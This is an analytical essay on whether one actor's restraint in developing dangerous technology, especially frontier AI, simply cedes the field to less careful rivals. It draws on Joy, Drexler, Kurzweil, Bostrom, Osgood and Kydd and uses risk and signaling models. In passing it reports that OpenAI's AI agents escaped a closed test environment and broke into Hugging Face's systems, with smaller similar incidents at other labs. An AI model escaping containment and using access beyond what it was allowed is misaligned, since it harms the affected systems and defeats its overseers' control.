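# Whether Restraint by Cautious Actors Leaves Dangerous Technology to Reckless Ones

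## What the objection to restraint says and where it comes from

When a scientist, a company or a government gives up work on a technology because it looks too dangerous, critics tend to reply that somebody else will do the work anyway, and do it worse. People made a version of this argument about the atomic bomb. In 2026 people are making it in the dispute over whether the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence should slow down.

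Suppose a careful AI laboratory is a few months ahead of its rivals and concludes that it cannot make its next model safe. It can stop training that model without waiting for a law or a treaty, but it cannot make its rivals stop. If they carry on, one of them will soon build a comparable model, and may have looked less hard for the danger. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this case in its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, Anthropic argues, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety work. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

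Unilateral restraint is one actor's decision to stop, slow or withhold a technology without a matching commitment from its rivals. Relinquishment goes further and means giving up the development of a technology, or of a whole field of knowledge, as too dangerous. A lead is the time, usually months, by which one developer or country is ahead of the next. A follower is a developer behind the leader and may depend on the leader's published work, models or hardware. Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them.

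People in this debate also speak of cautious and reckless actors, meaning developers who take more or less care over safety. They disagree about who deserves which label. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, compares an openly jingoistic case for winning the AI race with an anguished one by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which the better companies build dangerous AI early so they have time to make it safe. Buterin thinks the two plans are much the same in practice because both assume that "we are the good guys".

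### Joy's proposal

The modern debate began in April 2000, when Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay *Why the future doesn't need us* in the magazine *Wired*. Joy (2000) singled out genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of molecules) and robotics. Self-replication frightened him most, because an engineered organism or a tiny machine, unlike a bomb that goes off once, might copy itself without limit.

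He also thought these technologies would be much harder to keep from spreading. Nuclear weapons had required, at least for a time, rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes had tended to need large-scale activities. The newer technologies might need little beyond knowledge, so a small group or even one person could do enormous damage. Companies were also developing them for profit in the open market, whereas governments had developed the older weapons in their own laboratories.

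Joy rejected the alternatives. He thought colonising space would leave most people behind, and the dangers might follow the colonists. Defensive shields would come too late, and building them would be about as dangerous as the technologies they guarded against. His example was the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler's proposal for a kind of immune system for the biosphere, which Joy feared might attack the biosphere itself. The remaining option was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

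Joy mostly wanted humanity to agree on a common decision "as a species", rather than have somebody go first. He wanted verification, a way for each party to check that the others were keeping the agreement, modeled on biological weapons control but at a scale nobody had tried. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle on violators. He took hope from one case of one-sided restraint, the American abandonment of biological weapons. But his critics expected partial compliance at best, and they directed their objection at that outcome. Within months the philosopher Max More, in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), and then the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *Promise and Peril* (2000), replied that responsible people would comply and less careful ones would not.

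### Four claims in one objection

That reply, and most later versions of it, bundles together four claims:

1. Someone else will build the technology.
2. Whoever does so will take less care.
3. Defences against it will go unbuilt.
4. The actor who stops will lose influence over the outcome.

Any of these can be true while the others are false.

The objection depends on the replacement probability, which is the chance that another developer builds the technology if the cautious actor does not, and on how soon that would happen. A delay of ten years would leave much more time to prepare than one of three months, which would leave almost none. In frontier AI, replacement looks likely and fairly quick. American companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would cede the frontier to China, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026),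 and Chinese models that anyone can download are closing the gap. But the follower's speed partly depends on the leader. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A leader that stops may therefore also slow the rival it feared would replace it.

A project begun out of fear of a rival can also continue after that rival is gone. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the effort to build the first atomic bomb, was driven by fear that Hitler might get one. According to Joy, some of the physicists felt after Germany's defeat that perhaps the work should stop, but Oppenheimer argued for going on. His stated reason was that the United Nations, then about to form, ought to know about atomic weapons beforehand. Joy suspects the project continued simply because it had momentum.

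How much less care the replacement would take depends on who it is. Kurzweil had terrorists in mind, and few would dispute that they would be less careful than a university laboratory. The difference between two AI companies is harder to see. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at his own company. Labs that have all had incidents could still differ in how careful they are, but a company's claim to be the careful one is weak evidence.

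Even if a rival is certain to build the technology and really is more reckless, stopping doesn't necessarily make things worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cautious actor's version carries a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe and the reckless actor's 10 per cent. If there is only one job to fill, such as a single post in a weapons laboratory, a careful candidate who turns it down makes way for a careless one. On these figures, refusing does harm whenever the chance that the careless candidate takes the post is above one in five.

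AI companies, however, build in parallel rather than competing for one post, so the reckless company goes on building whether or not the cautious one does. The total risk is just under 12 per cent if both build (treating the two risks as independent) and 10 per cent if the cautious company stops. Stopping therefore helps a little, even when the rival is certain to build and is five times as dangerous. The existence of a worse rival doesn't settle the matter for parallel builders, though the objection is often put as if it did. To reverse the result, a critic has to show that the cautious company's work would have made the rival's technology safer, cutting its risk from 10 per cent to about 8 or lower. Critics make the claims about defences and influence to show this. (If whoever arrives first decides the outcome of the race, arriving first would count as an extreme kind of influence.)

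One argument against restraint is that protection requires the same knowledge as attack, so whoever gives up the technology also gives up the defence against it. More argued this against Joy in 2000, and Amodei now expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Joy took the opposite view of shields. The argument would fail if people could build the defences without first building the dangerous technology. It would also fail if no defence would work, because reaching the technology early would then give no protection.

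Influence is the vaguest of the four, and frontier companies rely on it heavily. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company that behaves well leads its competitors to do the same. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and he reports that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the company in the lead but also works to some extent for those behind, which would mean that a leader who falls back loses only part of its influence. Anthropic had put the point more starkly in June 2026. According to the newspaper Dawn, *When AI builds itself* warned that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation the company thinks is missing.

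Stopping work on a technology can itself influence others. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all said that AI development needs to slow down. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, note that this came after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a dire public warning. The order of events doesn't prove that the resignation caused the change, and Amodei gives two other reasons: the speed at which AI had begun to help build its successors and the Hugging Face break-in. Still, the sequence is at least weak evidence against the idea that people who leave have no further influence.

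### Who holds back, and from what

The strength of the same four claims depends on whether the actor is a scientist, a firm or a state. Joy endorsed a call by Hans Bethe, one of the most senior surviving members of the Manhattan Project, for all scientists to stop work on weapons of mass destruction. An employer can usually replace a scientist who heeds that call, unless the scientist's skill is rare. A frontier company is harder to replace, and it loses more by stopping. Huamani and Chan point out that the leading AI companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked, but that they face competitors and a White House that does not want to lose its edge over China, and that Anthropic also has a potentially record-breaking stock-market listing ahead.

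Unlike the other two, a state can bind every developer within its borders at once. Only foreign developers can then replace those that stop. There may be few of them if the technology needs rare materials or huge facilities, and a great many if it needs only knowledge.

So one may sensibly give different answers for different actors, for instance by accepting the strictest form of restraint for employees but rejecting it for countries. Alexander's label for that form, SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), covers all of them. Under the definition quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), worried employees should quit, worried companies should stop and worried countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, whatever they expect their rivals to do.

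What the actor gives up matters just as much. Joy wanted to restrain research itself, the most sweeping option, since it closes off benefits and defences along with the danger. Kurzweil accepted a narrower restraint. He backed a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists not develop physical devices able to replicate in a natural environment, which rules out one kind of design and leaves the rest of the field open.

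An actor can also permit the research and hold off on building. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in forced the company to pause its own model training. Or an actor can build the technology and not release it. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, could find security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. A company that holds back a model can still use it to work on defences, so the worry that defences will go unbuilt is much weaker. But the model could be stolen, or the company could lose control of it internally.

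Restraint on sales slows a follower that depends on the leader's hardware, which is the opposite of what the objection predicts. The United States limits exports of advanced AI chips, and Amodei and others want to keep those limits while seeking safety agreements with China. Such limits stop working once the follower can buy or make a good enough substitute.

### The objection in frontier AI

By 2026 people inside the AI industry were applying the argument to themselves. In February Anthropic replaced a policy that, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, had committed it to pause if its safeguards were not ready in time. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the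 tools for pacing, which means limiting how fast models improve rather than temporarily stopping the development of more capable ones.

People have taken four positions on the objection. Amodei wants to slow down but accepts much of the objection, and he calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. A second group would hold back first to get rivals to follow. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a company pause that ends if nobody joins it. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants a pause that shows China the United States is serious before the two negotiate. Supporters of the third position, conditional restraint, would commit to stop or slow only if named rivals do the same. A mutual pause is also Alexander's first choice, in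 a passage that Ben Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. The fourth position is that nobody should help build something that might kill everyone, even if others are certain to go ahead.

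## The case that restraint leaves development to less careful actors

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), fourteen years before Joy's essay, Eric Drexler considered most of the ways to stop a dangerous technology and rejected them all. He was writing about artificial intelligence and nanotechnology, especially assemblers, which are molecular machines that would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He warned that runaway copying machines might reduce the biosphere to dust in days. But he also worried a great deal about governments. A state with assemblers and advanced AI could arm itself with unprecedented speed, and it would no longer need its people as workers. Drexler thought a totalitarian state in that position might kill them. So the reckless actor in this early version of the objection is mainly a dictatorship, and only secondarily a careless laboratory.

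### Drexler's options

Drexler first considers personal restraint, in which individual researchers decline to do the dangerous work, and briefly dismisses it. He argues that most people already refrain because they aren't researchers, and that others will carry the work forward.

He treats local suppression, meaning laws against the research in one country or alliance, as worse than useless. A popular movement can halt research only where the people hold power, so its greatest possible success would give the lead to a more repressive state. A failed campaign would still waste activists' effort and alienate researchers who share their concerns.

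He grants that unilateral nuclear disarmament makes some sense, because nuclear weapons can smash an army but cannot occupy territory or rule people, and a disarmed population could still resist. But he argues that resistance would fail against a state with assemblers or advanced AI. The argument works if the technology gives its owner lasting control over everyone else, but it is much weaker if the technology mostly endangers whoever builds it, since a country that declines to build something it can't control has not really disarmed.

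Drexler finds a verifiable worldwide ban more promising, but sees two obstacles. The first is that negotiators would have no natural place to draw the line, because biochemistry leads gradually into nanotechnology and ordinary computing into AI, with medical, military and economic gains at each small step. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, need rare isotopes, which makes them distinct enough to define and, in principle, to ban. The second obstacle is that inspectors would be looking for microscopic machines and intangible software, so it would be hard to rule out that a hacker in a basement was close to a breakthrough.

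Suppressing the technology by force would work no better. One power would have to conquer and occupy rivals that have nuclear weapons, then give up the technology too and watch the whole world forever. If it stopped watching closely, a threat could emerge in secret, and nobody would have been allowed to work on defences.

Still, he doesn't recommend an all-out race, because he thinks the democracies couldn't keep such a project secret and the Soviet Union might attack while it still could. He also distrusts a balance of power, because with these technologies a lag of a single day could be fatal. He views joint development with the Soviets more favorably, and points out that verifying an arms-control deal would need inspections about as intimate as full cooperation. But joint development would leave two sides with equal weapons and no protection, like two gunmen facing each other with weapons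 drawn, and it would do nothing about accidents or third parties.

His own plan is for the democracies to keep a lead "comfortable enough for us to proceed with caution", since people who fear losing a race may panic. The democracies would use the time to build what he calls active shields, automated defences that work somewhat like white blood cells.

The best argument for this plan is that a dangerous replicator is far simpler to design than a system that can stop it, as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. Drexler also expects that people will need assemblers to build the shields at all. If so, there will be a dangerous period between the first assemblers and the first working shields, whoever leads. A careful leader could use that period well by isolating its experiments, releasing only machines that make a fixed range of products, giving scientists sealed miniature laboratories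 that destroy their contents when opened, and destroying the records of how it made the first assemblers. Drexler says these are only delaying tactics, but they are also forms of restraint. He explicitly wants "selective, intelligently targeted delay", though he opposes giving up the lead.

Drexler's plan requires a great deal of trust in the leader. He expects the leader to gain a temporary but overwhelming military advantage, and to use it to prevent opponents from catching up if the outcome of an arms race looks doubtful. He proposes checks and balances and as much openness as the mission allows. But he also asks readers to pretend, for simplicity, that "we (the good guys, attempting to be wise)" set the leader's policy. Forty years later, Buterin complains about the same assumption in the AI debate.

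The forecast behind this argument, that less careful actors will develop what careful ones hold back from, has not held up especially well. Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, wrote that tiny self-replicating machines were unnecessary because desktop-scale factories would be simpler and more efficient. He also complained that building things with molecular machines had been a taboo subject in the United States for a decade, and that the organisers of the national nanotechnology programme had made sure to spend nothing on it. The Soviet Union had fallen, and the United States, the leading power, had in effect dropped the field, more out of embarrassment than caution. Yet Drexler was still describing the technology as something to come. This is only one case, and the technology may just be very hard to build, but nobody else had stepped in and finished it as soon as expected.

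### Who obeys a ban

In Kurzweil's reply to Joy, the reckless actor is an underground developer rather than a rival state. He first argues that nobody can give up the dangerous technologies and keep the useful ones. He describes nanotechnology as the result of a trend towards miniaturisation across all of industry, pursued by a great many projects with different goals. Biotechnology, he adds, has produced human insulin and better AIDS treatments, and the same routine laboratories will soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. He quotes Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, to support the claim that good and bad technology cannot be separated, but rejects Kaczynski's remedy of renouncing all technology.

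If the same work produces both benefits and dangers, banning a broad field doesn't remove the demand for it. Kurzweil argues that development would go underground, beyond the reach of ethics or regulation, and that less responsible people such as terrorists "would have a monopoly on deadly expertise". The ban would also remove from the field the people best placed to detect underground development and build a defence against it.

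Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, surveys past attempts to ban or control technologies. Recreational drugs fit Kurzweil's account well. Prohibition drastically reduced scientific research into the drugs' use, while criminals found new ways to make fentanyl and new compounds that the law didn't cover. American attempts in the 1990s to limit the spread of strong encryption also largely failed, because code is easy to move. But most countries banned human reproductive cloning, and the bans appear to have worked, mainly because hardly anyone wanted the technology.

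Sandberg concludes that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides and enforces. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in small facilities, when the incentives are strong and when many parties have a say. None of the bans he looked at was completely effective. He says bans affect research and commercial development more than they affect the technologies themselves, since most researchers work openly, want to obey the law and depend on others for money and prestige.

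That last finding both supports and weakens Kurzweil's argument. A ban does drive out the responsible people first, as he says. But they are usually also the people who advance the field, and an underground may not get very far once the science has stalled. The drug makers managed because they needed little beyond some chemistry. Being the only ones with expertise helps an underground less when the field has stopped advancing or when using that expertise takes a factory.

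Kurzweil calls the narrower relinquishment he accepts "fine-grained". Besides the guideline against machines that replicate in a natural environment, he supports a ban on replicators that carry their own instructions. In a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, each machine would have to get its instructions from a secure central server, which would guard against unwanted copying. The safer design does the same useful job, so a responsible developer gives up little by accepting such a rule, and the rule creates no large unmet demand for underground developers to serve.

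A malicious developer would ignore it. For that case Kurzweil relies on regulators, police surveillance and defences specific to each technology. He takes some comfort from computer viruses, whose damage he puts at much less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the benefit people get from computers and networks. He grants that these viruses are rarely deadly, but thinks this helps his case, since people would respond far more intensely to a threat that was. The comparison is still weak, because computer networks can recover from a steady trickle of successful attacks, so a defence that nearly always works is good enough for them. It might not be good enough against a self-spreading pathogen, since a single failure could be catastrophic.

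Max More raises the same problem in his Extropy Institute essay. He argues that less cautious or less benevolent developers will refuse even Kurzweil's fine-grained limits, so open societies have to speed up and get the most advanced knowledge first. Like Drexler, he equates unilateral relinquishment with unilateral disarmament. As evidence that a global agreement would fail, he points out that governments could not prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these weapons are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect.

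More also objects to how Joy frames the choice. He compares it to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and disbelief risks damnation. Relinquishment would be a similar bet if it required little sacrifice and greatly reduced the chance of extinction. More argues that it meets neither condition, because global relinquishment has practically no chance of succeeding and would leave people suffering and dying from diseases, among which he includes ageing, that the new technologies could cure.

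He then goes further than most people in this debate would. He says that even if relinquishment improved humanity's chances of survival, it would not be the most ethical choice, because he finds mere survival inadequate compared with knowledge and progress. This argument does not depend on reckless actors, so someone who accepts it would oppose stopping even if every rival had stopped too.

### Whether everything gets built in the end

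Drexler, Kurzweil and More all treat the technologies as more or less inevitable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) gives that idea a precise form in *The Future of Humanity*. His technological completion conjecture holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. On this view, neglecting a capability only postpones it, because somebody reaches it by an indirect route or general progress makes the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

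The completion conjecture could be false. Bostrom notes that a capability might be physically possible but too difficult to develop with any amount of effort, or that people might be able to develop it but never do so, even while other research continues. The conjecture also doesn't specify when a technology will be developed. Charles Babbage conceived a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and, as Sandberg recounts, engineers finished most of one of his machines by 1991, although the workshops of Babbage's day could probably have made it. That wait of more than 150 years is consistent with the conjecture. A company deciding whether to stop this year needs to know whether a rival will build the technology within a few years, and the conjecture can't be used to predict that.

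The unilateralist's curse, as Sandberg and others call it, is a better reason to expect a quick replacement. Suppose many independent groups can each take some harmful step, and all of them mean well and agree about what counts as good. Their estimates of the step's value will still vary, and if they can't share information or coordinate, the step happens as soon as one group mistakenly judges it worthwhile. If each group has a 5 per cent chance of making that mistake (an invented figure), the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95ⁿ for n groups, or about 64 per cent for twenty groups and over 99 per cent for a hundred.

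So the objection doesn't require anyone to have bad intentions, only that many groups are able to proceed. But the same reasoning is awkward for any group that justifies going ahead by saying it is careful, because among groups with equally good intentions, the first to proceed will tend to be the one with the lowest estimate of the risk.

Bostrom does not think the conjecture makes restraint pointless. In a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014), quoted in the forum post *Differential technological development*, he discusses scientists who protest that cutting funds for a risky field is futile because somebody else will do the work. He replies that it also matters who develops a technology, when, and in what context. This leads to the principle of differential technological development, which is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Bostrom (2019) argues in *The Vulnerable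 World Hypothesis* that even if every technology is bound to arrive, it is better if the defence comes before the weapon, or at least soon after it.

The principle partly supports each side. Under it, individual researchers should stay out of certain work whatever others are doing, such as bioweapons or laser enrichment of uranium, which could make bomb material easier to produce. But according to a 2002 passage quoted in the same post, advances that help attack and defence equally are neutral for security unless "countries we identify as responsible" make them, in which case they are an advantage. Bostrom also wanted superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human minds, to come early because it could reduce other dangers. That is close to Drexler's case for a careful leader. Yet the 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*, ends by advising governments to move gradually from seeking security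 through unilateral strength to building an international system that can prevent arms races.

By 2019 Bostrom was doubtful about how much one careful actor could do. He writes that if a technology might cause a disaster by accident, a more cautious first developer could help, but only if an "onrush of incautious actors" does not follow, or if the world has somehow become stable in the meantime. This point is usually made against restraint, since one actor's caution changes little when others press on, but it counts equally against trying to arrive first. A careful leader achieves very little by building the technology safely if ten careless followers then build it too, which is why Drexler needed his shields.

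### The argument as an inequality

When companies build in parallel, each adds its own risk. Drexler considered a different kind of race, in which whoever finishes first determines the outcome for everyone. The objection to restraint is strongest under this assumption, and the whole argument can then be written in one line of algebra.

Let q be the chance that the cautious actor is first if it continues. Let h_c be the chance of catastrophe if the cautious actor gets there first, and h_r the chance if the reckless actor does. Let s be the replacement probability, here the chance that the reckless actor builds the technology once the cautious one has stopped. Then:

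Risk if the cautious actor continues = q·h_c + (1 − q)·h_r

Risk if it stops = s·h_r

Stopping is worse when the second figure is larger than the first, and dividing through by h_r gives the condition on s:

s > 1 − q·(1 − h_c/h_r)

Suppose a cautious actor has a 70 per cent chance of developing a technology first, and a rival has the remaining 30 per cent. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if the cautious actor is first and 30 per cent if the rival is. If the cautious actor continues, the total risk is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.16. If it stops, the risk is 0.30 × s, where s is the probability that the rival then develops the technology, so stopping is worse only if s is above about 0.53. The rival would be first 30 per cent of the time even if the cautious actor continued, so s is unlikely to be below 0.3 unless the rival depends on the cautious actor's work. A threshold of 0.53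 is therefore not hard to reach, and on these numbers the objection to restraint looks strong.

The case weakens quickly if the cautious actor is less careful than it thinks. If h_c rises to 0.25, still below the 0.30 that the table assumes for the rival throughout, the risk of continuing becomes 0.265, and s has to exceed about 0.88 for the case to hold. A low q also weakens the case, because an actor that will probably lose the race prevents little by staying in it.

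| Chance of being first (q) | Cautious actor's risk (h_c) | Risk if it continues | Stopping is worse if s exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.265 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.97 |

The objection to restraint is therefore strongest for leaders with a large safety advantage, and much weaker for a company in fourth place or one whose precautions are only slightly better than everyone else's.

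The formula leaves out delay, which may be its most serious omission. It uses the same h_r whether the rival finishes next month or in ten years, but h_r should fall if people use the extra time to improve defences or learn how to build the technology safely. In the first example, even if replacement is certain (s = 1), stopping is still safer if the delay lowers h_r from 0.30 to below 0.16. In the second example, h_r only has to fall below 0.265, a cut of about an eighth. These figures illustrate Bostrom's point about timing, and they show that "somebody will build it anyway" can be true without settling whether to stop.

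The formula also leaves out the harm done by delay. It counts only catastrophes, so it omits the delayed cures that More worries about. Nor does it include the danger of waiting while other threats remain that the technology might have reduced, which was Bostrom's reason in 2002 for wanting superintelligence early. With s at 0.5, stopping in the first example gives a risk of 0.15, slightly better than continuing. Adding two percentage points for dangers that persist during the wait makes stopping slightly worse. The formula also holds rivals' behaviour fixed, though a rival may relax or speed up when the leader stops.

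Drexler thinks s is close to 1, that the democracies have a high q, and that an oppressive state's h_r is enormous, so he sees a strong case against stopping. Joy expects the defences to come too late or to be as dangerous as the weapons, in which case a careful builder is not much safer than a careless one. As h_c approaches h_r, the threshold for s approaches 1, and at worst stopping does no good. Kurzweil and Joy differ mostly over s, which Kurzweil thinks is high for a whole field. For the narrow restrictions he favours, Kurzweil would expect the loss from compliance to be small and would rely on the defences to deal with the remaining violators.

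Bostrom describes a further position, in which safety plays no part in the argument. Just after the futility argument in *Superintelligence*, in a passage that *Differential technological development* also reproduces, he remarks that researchers almost never ask governments to withhold extra money on the grounds that foreigners will do the work anyway. One explanation is self-serving bias. Another is that a technology may bring a small benefit to the country that invents it and a larger harm to everybody. If the harm will come regardless, even a fairly altruistic scientist might decide to take the benefit. He imagines the announcement that a device will soon destroy the world, followed by the words "Fortunately, we got the grant to build it!" In the formula, this is the case where s is 1 and h_c equals h_r, so continuing and stopping carry the same risk and private gain decides between them.

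From outside, that scientist is hard to tell apart from Drexler's careful leader, since both say that somebody else would build it. They differ in the gap between h_c and h_r, and the person estimating that gap is usually the one who wants to continue. Suppose s is 0.7 and a company believes its own h_c is 0.10. It calculates a risk of catastrophe of 0.16 if it continues and 0.21 if it stops, so it continues in good conscience. If its true h_c is 0.25, the risk from continuing is 0.265, and the company has made a catastrophe more likely even though every other number in its argument was right.

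## The case for holding back first so that others follow

People who favor holding back first argue that a rival's plans depend partly on what the cautious actor does, whereas critics of restraint usually treat those plans as settled. A rival may be racing out of fear, copying the leader's work, or doing what everyone else in the field does.

### Giving up a weapon without preconditions

Joy stressed that the United States had abandoned biological weapons "without preconditions", and he explained the decision largely as self-interest. Creating the weapons would have taken enormous effort, but terrorists, rogue states and others could then have copied them easily. A country in that position is safer if it never develops the weapons, even if nobody follows its example.

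This reasoning suits a technology that is hard to invent and easy to copy. It is much weaker if a rival could invent it just as quickly without help. Frontier AI seems to fall in between, since a new model takes a lot of money and skill to train, but a finished one is a file that a thief can copy.

Joy also wanted the example to spread. The treaties of 1972 and 1993 extended the bans on biological and chemical weapons to other countries, and he hoped that success with nuclear weapons would turn relinquishment into a habit. He expected verification to be hardest where forbidden work looks most like legitimate work. Nuclear tests leave measurable radioactivity, but genetic engineering and robotics are ordinary commercial activities, so inspectors would have to look inside companies and their computer networks. Joy expected strong resistance over privacy and trade secrets, and suggested new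 protections for intellectual property to make the openness easier to accept. His oath for scientists would also help with verification, because colleagues may notice violations that inspectors miss.

### Osgood's small steps

The psychologist Charles Osgood worked out a more detailed plan for going first in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called it GRIT, for graduated reciprocation in tension reduction. He thought an arms race already consists of unilateral steps, each provoking another, so the same process might run in reverse. The sociologist Horowitz, in *Unilateral Initiatives*, quotes Mulford Sibley, who similarly pointed out that no international agreement had produced the arms race.

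Osgood (1983), in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, restated the plan as ten rules. A country publicly announces a small concession in advance and presents it as part of a policy of reducing tension. It invites the opponent to respond but doesn't specify how, because a precise request sounds like a demand. Then it carries out the concession on schedule, whether or not the opponent has promised anything, and makes it easy to check. If the opponent responds in kind, the next step can be riskier. If not, the country keeps taking steps of about the same size for a considerable period, which Osgood compares to steadily pounding on a nail.

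Throughout, the country keeps enough nuclear force to retaliate and enough conventional force to meet an attack. It also spreads its concessions across regions and types of weapon, so it doesn't become weak in any one place. Osgood warned against starting with a large, sudden concession, which an opponent might read as a loss of nerve.

Osgood thought governments had really tried the plan only once, in 1963, when President Kennedy stopped atmospheric nuclear tests and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev responded by stopping production of strategic bombers. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), Kennedy knew Osgood's book, and the halt in testing quickly led to the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

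Osgood's plan is hard to apply to AI because it requires the side making concessions to stay strong enough to protect itself. A country that can retaliate after a nuclear attack remains fairly safe even if its opponent builds more bombs, so it can risk a few unanswered concessions. An AI company has no obvious equivalent. Its protection is a lead of some months, and a pause uses up that lead. Osgood came to worry more about opponents who take advantage of concessions. Bidgood, a scholar of nuclear diplomacy, notes that Osgood's 1980 version of the criteria put much more emphasis on protection than the original had.

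### Why a rival might believe a costly step

A hostile state can promise restraint as easily as a peaceful one, so promises are weak evidence of intent. A concession is stronger evidence if a hostile state would be less willing to make it. The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a theory of reassurance on this difference. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), he finds that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation.

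*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out a version of his model with simple payoffs. Each player either cooperates by holding back or competes, without knowing whether the other is benign or hostile.

| Outcome for the player | Benign player | Hostile player |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2 | 1 |
| It competes while the other holds back | 1 | 2 |
| Both compete | 0 | 0 |
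| It holds back while the other competes | −1 | −1 |

Both types of player lose equally from holding back alone. But a hostile player that holds back gives something up even when the other side cooperates, because it would rather have exploited that cooperation.

Suppose each player thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is benign, and they play two rounds for equal stakes. A benign player who holds back in the first round can expect to break even in that round (⅓ × 2 − ⅔ × 1 = 0) and to gain 0.67 in the second if its restraint convinces a benign opponent. Competing from the start would bring it only 0.33. A hostile player can expect 0.67 from exploiting the opponent at once, but only 0.33 from feigning restraint to exploit it later. So only benign players hold back in the first round, which lets each player tell whether the other is benign.

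This depends on the size of the first step. If the first round is worth only a fifth as much as the second, a hostile player does better by faking. If it is worth three times as much, a benign player won't take the risk. Let t be the chance that the opponent is benign, and α the first-round stakes as a multiple of the second-round stakes. With these payoffs, and t below one half, restraint separates the two types when

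2t ≤ α ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t)

The range runs from 0.67 to 2 at t = ⅓, but only from 0.20 to 0.25 at t = 0.1. Kydd concludes optimistically that some suitable first step exists however little the players trust each other. That is true here, but two very suspicious rivals would have to get its size almost exactly right.

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in a game with 321 people, nearly all undergraduates. When the first round carried a fifth of the later stakes, benign players made less than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves. When it carried twice the later stakes, they made nearly 85 per cent, so cooperating at higher stakes was better evidence that a player was benign. Pairs of benign players later cooperated most often when the first-round stakes were middling, as the model predicts. But where trust was low, 60 to 80 per cent of benign pairs ended up in conflict even at middling stakes.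 Students playing for about a dollar are only a rough guide to governments. Still, if people distrust each other this much in a game with known odds, governments and companies probably don't do much better.

The model also helps show which AI pauses reveal a company's intentions. When OpenAI paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, rivals could learn little about its intentions, because a ruthless company with the same problem might also have paused. A pause by a company whose models were selling well and causing no problems would tell them more, because a ruthless company in that position would want to keep going.

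### How an example spreads

In Osgood's and Kydd's accounts, restraint works mainly by making the rival less afraid. That could matter in AI. Axios reported in July 2026 that Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could drive governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. A rival racing out of fear can relax a little when the leader slows, but one that wants profit or supremacy will more likely see a chance to get ahead.

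A leader can also slow its followers, even hostile ones, by giving them less to copy, though only until they do the research themselves. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suggests that AI labs should publish less of the research that helps others. She cites the physicist Leo Szilárd and his colleagues, who tried to keep nuclear research from helping Germany in the 1940s. Researchers sent their papers to journals to establish that they had made the discoveries, but asked the journals to delay publication indefinitely.

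Stigma works more slowly and may reach further. Grace points out that people coordinate all the time without treaties. Hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, even people who find them more beautiful, because it would be odd. Her more serious example is genetically modifying humans. It might make a country more competitive, yet countries barely pursue it, and as far as she knows they never explicitly agreed not to. Someone in China who used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on babies went to prison.

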